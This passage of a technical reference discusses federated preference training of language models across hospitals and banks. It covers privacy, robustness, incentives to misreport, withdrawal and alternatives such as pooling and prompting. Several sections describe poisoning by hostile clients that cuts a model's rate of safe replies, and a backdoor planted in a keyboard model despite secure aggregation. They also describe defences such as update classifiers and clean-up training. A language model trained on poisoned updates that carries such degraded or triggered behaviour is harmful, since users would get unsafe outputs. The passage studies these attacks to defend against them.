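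### Privacy, inspection and honest disagreement

The server needs to see individual updates to apply any of these rules, but secure aggregation shows it only their sum. *Federated Learning Security* (Martinez del Rincon and Alouani) describes this as a trade-off between privacy and integrity. Even a server that could see every update might be unable to tell a hospital's honest disagreement from an attack.

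Tao and colleagues had more success inspecting updates. They trained a simple classifier on labelled good and bad LoRA updates, then reduced the weight of clients whose updates looked bad. With three bad clients out of ten, this raised the share of safe replies from 14.8% to 77.1%.

That result is less reassuring for hospitals, because the good and bad examples came from different datasets. The classifier may have partly learned to tell the datasets apart, in which case it could also flag an honest hospital with unusual charts. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may not work with a different base model, and that it assumes clients initialise their adapters with the random seed used in the classifier's training.

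Cryptography can reduce the conflict between hiding updates and checking them. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) discusses protocols that combine robust rules with private aggregation. Other protocols check that each hidden update meets an agreed condition, such as a limit on its size. But these protocols do not make an update easier to interpret than it would be if it were visible.

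Jiang and colleagues say that a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads misinformation could produce indistinguishable gradients. The researchers know of no method that handles this, but they suggest choosing a few trusted "anchor" clients and filtering out updates that differ too much from theirs. This would make attacks harder, but whoever chose the anchors would also decide how much disagreement is acceptable.

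Differential privacy makes the problem worse. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, give a lower bound for estimating the clients' mean when each client makes its own messages private. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n} + \eta G^2.$$

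Here $\eta$ is the share of bad clients, $n$ is the number of clients, $d$ is the number of parameters and $G^2$ measures how much honest clients differ. The last term remains even without privacy noise, so differences among honest clients limit every robust rule. The first term means that, for a fixed error, halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the tolerable share of bad clients to a quarter.

One method reaches this bound, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of bad clients, and it was tested with only seven clients and 69 parameters. According to Allouah and colleagues, medical consortia usually choose privacy and efficiency over robustness. They cite an experiment in which poisoning the data of 10% of hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance.

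### Defences that need no inspection

The server can repair the model after combining the updates. Ye, Chai and colleagues trained the damaged model for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples, including safe replies to harmful requests and helpful replies to ordinary ones. This table continues the test with three bad clients out of ten.

| Model | Safe replies | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No bad clients | 66.2% | 4.19 |
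| Three bad clients, no clean-up | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| Clean-up with an existing dataset | 44.2% | 4.11 |
| Clean-up with examples from another model | 84.2% | 4.23 |
| Clean-up with examples from the damaged model | 72.9% | 3.73 |

Clean-up works with secure aggregation because it needs only the combined model. It adds safety training, which is how two of the repaired models became safer than the one with no bad clients. But whoever runs the server has to know what a good answer looks like. They can write refusals of harmful requests, but they don't know whether the burns unit's clinicians wanted the terse draft or the full one, so clean-up would not correct the unit's swapped labels.

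Clients can also filter their data before training. In *FedDetox*, each client runs a small classifier that flags unsafe prompts. For each flagged prompt, the client makes a refusal the chosen answer and the original answer the rejected one. This reduced compliance with harmful requests from 30.8% to 14.0%, while deleting the flagged examples reduced it to 25.6%. The TruthfulQA score rose only to 38.9%, regaining less than half of the drop caused by the bad data.

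The filter works only if the client runs it, so it protects against careless clients but not hostile ones. In hospitals, where charts routinely describe overdoses, suicide attempts and violence, a filter built for chatbots might also flag ordinary charts and train the model to refuse to summarise them.

Before releasing a model, the hospitals can run shared tests on invented charts and harmful requests, and each can test it privately on its own held-out pairs. If one hospital reports a serious decline, they can return to an earlier version. These tests can detect a problem without identifying who caused it. Training the model with and without a suspected hospital would help, but subtracting one summed update from the other would reveal that hospital's update. Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase. Allouah and colleagues cite a keyboard model in which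 two compromised phones planted such behaviour despite secure aggregation and privacy noise.

Contracts and audits are practical for a small group of known hospitals. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls for data quality procedures that work across separate sites. The hospitals could require every site to label the same invented pairs, check its exports for swapped columns and have two clinicians label a sample of its data. Each hospital could also keep training logs so that an auditor on site could repeat a round and compare the result with the update the hospital sent.

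The *TechDispatch* also suggests that statistical similarity between datasets gives some assurance of quality. For preference data, judging quality by similarity would have the same flaw as the trimmed mean, because the children's hospital would look unreliable just for having different patients.

### When honesty doesn't pay

A hospital can benefit from misreporting its preferences when the hospitals share updates, just as it can when they share scores. In the five-hospital example, the mean moves the parameter up by 0.5, but the children's hospital wants it to fall by 1.4. It could get that result by reporting −10.9. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses this incentive, and *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) finds that it is strongest for unusual clients with large datasets. The median removes the incentive in this example because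 it is 0.9 whether the hospital reports −1.4 or −10.9, but the same insensitivity to outlying reports lets the majority override an honest minority.

A method is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ parties achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, or 20% with five hospitals. The proof uses a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one party or choose only between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can serve the group very badly.

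One proposal is to learn each party's reward separately and take the median of each parameter across parties. A party then gains almost nothing by lying, provided the policy can adjust each feature of its answers independently. However, part of the error bound shrinks only as the number of parties grows, so the guarantee is weak for five hospitals.

Rules that help dissatisfied parties also give each party an incentive to understate its scores. Under APPA, from Srewa and colleagues, true reward histories of 0.6 and 0.5 give two hospitals weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the first subtracts 0.2 from every score it reports, its history settles at 0.4 and the weights are reversed. The lie is hard to detect because the hospital still ranks all the answers in the same order. *Fairis* (2026) proves that there is a similar weakness in a different fairness rule, which favours clients whose fairness score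 is close to the overall score. A client can gain weight every round by reporting the overall score as its own.

The simplest lie a hospital can tell is about how much data it has, which sets its weight in FedAvg. If five hospitals have 300 pairs each and one claims 3,000, its weight rises from 20% to 71%. Secure aggregation can hide these counts too, so the hospitals should agree on a maximum and have an auditor check the records.

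A free-rider that returns the shared model unchanged also slows everyone else's training, because its copy counts toward the average. The other hospitals could require a minimum number of audited preference pairs, but a small hospital with few patients might be unable to meet it. Yang and colleagues treat the fair division of contributions and benefits as an open problem. They also propose that each party should do at least as well as it would alone, but a free-rider easily meets that condition.

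## How close is this to use in hospitals and banks, and what are the alternatives?

Several federations now connect hospitals, and a few of them tune language models, but none of the projects described below had reported training on preference pairs by December 2026.

### What have real institutions run?

The closest parallel to the five hospitals is a group of four American cancer centres. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is funding them in 2026 to fine-tune MedGemma, a medical language model, and combine their LoRA adapters, according to its *Federated Learning*. FedDPO exchanges adapters in the same way but trains on preferences. These centres want to match patients with clinical trials, and a patient either meets a trial's criteria or doesn't. When NCI (2026) announced a September talk about the network, the centres were still trying to improve matching, and NCI gave no results.

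The best-documented project is the Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network. In *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) describe how nine institutions in five countries spent three years trying to train clinical language models to find implants and adverse drug reactions in patients' notes. In *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network*, Chomutare, Babic and colleagues (2024) report the first technical test, which linked six sites, two of them hospitals. The sites extracted medical terms from a public dataset and reached an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.97 in a simulation with two clients. The test showed that the connections worked, but it used no patient records and only one language. Peltonen and Chomutare give no accuracy figures for a model trained on patients' notes, and say that legal and organisational problems limited progress.

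Other federations are further from preference training. Fred Hutch (2026) reports that the Cancer AI Alliance spent a year building its platform and is now testing eight projects on de-identified data from four cancer centres. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes an Alliance project in which a team is fine-tuning a language model on structured health records to predict later diagnoses, treatments and test results. The model learns from what happened to patients, so nobody has to judge its answers. A network run by the company Apheris connects several hospitals with data from more than 50,000 patients, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026), but the published example is a model that marks lesions in brain scans.

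Outside medicine, three American nuclear weapons laboratories have trained a prototype language model together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* explains that the laboratories averaged their model weights after each pass over the data. J.P. Morgan's *Project AIKYA* describes how the bank and BNY tested federated learning on transaction data, though they used it to detect anomalies rather than to align a language model.

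Even these projects are unusual. Peltonen and Chomutare cite a review of 612 healthcare studies on federated learning. About 32 of them (5.2%) involved a real clinical application.

Private learning is much further along on consumer devices. Google trains keyboard models on what people type. Apple has described a method in which the devices of consenting users compare synthetic messages with recent emails and return a noisy vote for the closest one, much as clients do in POPri. Both companies control the software on every device and have enough users for the noise to hide each person's contribution. The hospitals would have to negotiate changes that Apple can ship in an update, and with only five of them, each one's contribution is harder to hide.

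### What do the benchmarks leave out?

With so few deployments, most of the evidence comes from public datasets. The most realistic one for preferences is in *FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024). Earlier experiments mostly divided datasets among clients artificially. In this one, each client is a real person who compared chatbot answers, which preserves the real differences in what people ask and like. It is still very different from the running example.

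| | Chatbot comparisons | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 747 people | 5 institutions |
| Preference pairs per client | 13 on average | A few hundred |
| Who labels for one client | One person | Several clinicians |
| Prompt | 69 tokens on average | A chart of several thousand words |
| Data | Public, mostly English | Confidential, in the local language |
| Test of the result | Automatic scores on general requests | Clinicians' choices on their own patients |

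Alpaca-7B, the base model, had an average conversation score of 5.14 out of ten before preference training, 5.37 after local-only training and 5.75 after FedAvg. On harmful requests, its safety rate rose from 9.4% to 11.0% with local training and to 16.2% with FedAvg. But the local result averages two randomly chosen clients, and a typical client had about 13 preference pairs, so almost any method that used thousands of pairs should have done better. A hospital training alone on 300 pairs would be a much stronger baseline. The tests also used the same general requests for everyone, so they don't show whether the shared model gave each person the kind of answer they preferred.

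The benchmark's evidence that people's preferences differ is weaker than it looks. It includes a chart showing that the share of pairs in which a person chose the longer answer varies widely from person to person. But with only 13 pairs per person, chance alone would spread most people's shares between about 33% and 87%, even if everyone had the same 60% probability of choosing the longer answer.

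Other preference experiments, such as those of Koo and colleagues, use more artificial clients and smaller models. Banks have even less evidence to draw on. Flower's *Finance LLM Leaderboard* ranks federated models by how well they classify the sentiment of financial text. The top two entries use the same 7-billion-parameter model and score 84.6 and 75.5, but the higher-scoring one exchanges eight times as much data. A bank that wants better replies to refused loan applicants would learn little from either score.

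### Weights, hardware and approvals

FedDPO requires every client to hold the model's weights, which rules out the strongest models because their developers keep the weights private. The hospitals could partly avoid this limit by training a small open reward model together, generating several drafts of each summary with a closed model, and using the reward model to pick one. They would still need a contract that allows the developer's system to process their charts.

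With an open model, the computing requirements are probably manageable. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model with about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, which fits on one consumer card. Training across three sites took about seven GPU-hours in total. The hospitals would need considerably more memory, because Li and colleagues limited inputs to 800 tokens, a fraction of the length of the San Francisco charts, and DPO has to process two answers per chart. The Nordic-Baltic network required at least one graphics processor at each site, but some of its partners had whole clusters, and in a synchronised round the fast sites have to wait for the slow ones.

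Staff time may cost more than hardware. Chomutare and colleagues say each site needs someone who understands the code in every training job. Peltonen and Chomutare report that firewall settings alone took weeks. They argue that most of the budget for such a project should go to coordination, governance and helping the different professions understand each other.

The hospitals also need to agree on how to label data. In the Nordic-Baltic workshops, even "data quality" meant different things to different professions. Such definitions can matter a lot. On the notes from Yale, Li and colleagues' model had an F1 score of 0.730 when it had to mark exactly the same words as the annotators and 0.854 when overlapping words were enough, which means much of the apparent error was about where a phrase begins and ends.

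For discharge summaries, the hospitals should agree on whether clinicians check each draft against the chart, whether they may call a tie, and whether a draft with an invented dose always loses. Each hospital should decide for itself how long a good summary is, unless they really agree. If a guideline forced the children's hospital to prefer shorter summaries, its data would be consistent with the other hospitals' data but useless for its own clinicians.

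Someone also has to approve what enters and leaves each site. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, a study of real hospitals, the partners had to agree on each algorithm before it could run at a site. Peltonen and Chomutare add that every model update needs a security review. The first FedDPO experiment ran for 100 rounds. With all five hospitals in each round, manual review would mean 500 approvals. The hospitals could instead approve the procedure once and check updates automatically, or choose a method that needs few rounds. Li and colleagues used only two rounds, though their task had clearer answers.

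A single agreement can cover much of this. The three weapons laboratories put their rules for handling data and transferring weights into one memorandum, and the American cancer centres have been drafting a member agreement and bylaws. Ownership is harder to settle, and Peltonen and Chomutare know of no convincing answer to who owns a model that six institutions in five countries trained together.

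### What happens when a hospital withdraws?

If a hospital leaves and deletes its preference pairs, the shared model still contains what it learned from them. The law may require the other participants to remove that influence, depending on whether the model counts as personal data, but the departing hospital may insist on it anyway.

Subtracting a departed hospital's past updates does not remove its influence, because the other hospitals computed their own updates in response. Suppose two hospitals train one parameter that starts at 0. Hospital 1's target is 1, hospital 2's is −1, and in each round each hospital sends an update that would move the parameter halfway to its target. Hospital 1 sends +0.5, hospital 2 sends −0.5, and the average leaves the parameter at 0, so every round is the same. If hospital 2 leaves after ten rounds, hospital 1's updates add up to 5, but if hospital 1 had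 trained alone, the parameter would have stopped at about 1. With secure aggregation, the server does not have the individual updates, so it cannot subtract them.

The reliable remedy is to retrain without the departing hospital. Training an adapter takes only seven GPU-hours, but every remaining site has to repeat its part and approve the result. To limit the disruption, the hospitals could collect withdrawals, including those of individual patients, and retrain on a fixed date, such as once a year. They should also record everything that depends on the shared model. In FedBis, removing one hospital means training a new selector, relabelling the server's answers and training a new policy. Hospitals also have to delete their local copies, and nobody can recall weights that they have published.

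Some designs make it easier to withdraw data. For example, a linear reward model on frozen features can be retrained without the withdrawn data in minutes. Record-level differential privacy may be enough when one patient withdraws, but not when a whole hospital does.

### Could each hospital tune a model alone?

A hospital that tunes a model only on its own data avoids nearly all of these problems, since no other hospital has to approve anything and a withdrawal affects only one model. A hospital with plenty of preference pairs, or with preferences that few others share, doesn't need federation.

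A hospital can test whether it has enough preference pairs by training on a quarter, a half and all of them, and measuring accuracy on held-out pairs each time. If accuracy has levelled off, more pairs of the same kind will add little. The test is rough. With 100 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. The test can also miss a shortage of labels for rare cases, where partners would help most.

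Published comparisons tend to make single-site training look worse than it is. Li and colleagues tested models on one hospital's notes and report that their two-site federated model scored 0.860 at linking related medical terms, compared with 0.648 for single-site training. But the 0.648 is an average of two models, one trained on that hospital's notes and one trained on the other site's. If the other site's model had scored 0.45, the hospital's own would have scored 0.846, close to the federated model's 0.860. A hospital deciding whether to join needs to know how its own model scored, and the average doesn't show this.

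Small sites may still gain from federated learning. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* used records of 22,234 people from six sites to predict deaths and illnesses. Federated models did substantially better than models trained at single sites, and the gain varied with each site's size and how much the sites differed.

Large banks often choose to tune a model without partners, because they have many customers and compete with their potential partners. Forrester's *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat* predicts that many institutions will get better returns from adapting existing models with their own data than from building new ones. A small bank that sees few cases of a particular type of fraud has more reason to look for partners.

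### Could they pool the data after all?

A secure research environment is a system where approved staff can analyse records but cannot copy them out. If all five hospitals are allowed to put their charts in one, they can run ordinary DPO there. This avoids averaging error and client drift, and staff can check the labels. In the intensive-care study of three hospital systems, training on pooled data also produced better models than FedAvg.

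Federation is therefore hard to justify when the hospitals share an owner or already have such an environment, as the London trust with the drafting tool did. Pooling doesn't help when a law, a contract or a hospital board forbids the records from leaving, which is more likely across borders or between competing banks. Pooling also puts all the charts in one place, where a single breach could expose them. Someone still has to approve releasing the finished model, because the environment protects only the data inside it.

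### Could they write down what they want?

Clinicians can often say why they prefer a draft, for example because it lists the pending tests or leaves out normal results. The hospitals could put such rules in a shared document and have a language model compare drafts against it. This form of AI feedback produces preference pairs without collecting clinicians' choices. Each hospital could generate the pairs from its own charts, or a server could generate them from invented charts. Some federated experiments already rely on AI labels. In the first FedDPO experiment, an AI had scored one of the two datasets, so any client with access to that AI could have labelled its own data without a partner.

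IO+'s *EPFL launches the world's first fully open medical LLMs* (2026) describes a larger effort of this kind. Researchers in Lausanne adapted open models using public medical data, material from more than 46,000 clinical guidelines, and clinician-reviewed synthetic cases. Their strongest model improved by 6.6 percentage points on medical exams. Those exams test knowledge, so the gain doesn't show how well the model chooses which true facts belong in a summary, which is what the hospitals disagree about.

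The hospitals can run a small test of whether their document is good enough. They give the document to the AI judge, have the judge label 200 pairs that two clinicians have already labelled separately, and compare the rates of agreement. If the judge agrees with a clinician about as often as the clinicians agree with each other, collecting thousands more labels will probably add little. If it agrees much less often, the clinicians are using criteria they haven't written down, and learning from their choices is still useful. The judge may also have biases, such as favouring long answers, which all the hospitals would then share.

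### Could a prompt do the job?

Each hospital can also give a strong existing model its own instructions. A cancer centre might ask for a full treatment history and a general hospital for half a page. Hospitals already prompt existing models this way, as in all the summary projects at the start of this reference. Hospitals with conflicting preferences can each use their own prompt. Staff can change a prompt in an afternoon, and a hospital can withdraw by deleting its prompt.

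Experiments on small models may overstate the need for training. Li and colleagues compared their federated model with GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, but gave GPT-4o no examples. On one set of notes, GPT-4o scored 0.602 for exact matches, compared with 0.866 for the federated model. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.834 when partial overlaps counted as matches, so most of its errors were about where phrases begin and end. A few examples in the prompt might have fixed many of these errors, and newer models are stronger.

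Prompts are less useful when clinicians can't describe what they want, when a model repeatedly fails to follow an instruction, or when a hospital isn't allowed to send charts to the model's developer. Running an open model on the hospital's own machines solves the last problem, though it may follow complicated instructions less well.

Hospitals and banks can also share prompts or rules instead of model weights. In an example from Yang and colleagues, banks checking customers' identities share a rule to standardise the spelling of transliterated names before searching a register. Everyone can read such a rule before adopting it, but a carelessly written one might include details of a private case.

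Yang and colleagues propose that a party should adopt a shared item only if it improves results on the party's own held-out tasks by more than twice an error bound. For one item, scores between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the required gain on $n$ tasks is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 300 tasks, a hospital would reject any rule that improved its results by less than 17 percentage points. To accept a gain of 5 points, it would need about 3,500 tasks. The bound is deliberately cautious, and the hospital would usually need fewer tasks if it compared both versions on the same charts. Still, a hospital that has too few judgements to train a model may also have too few to tell whether a partner's advice helps.
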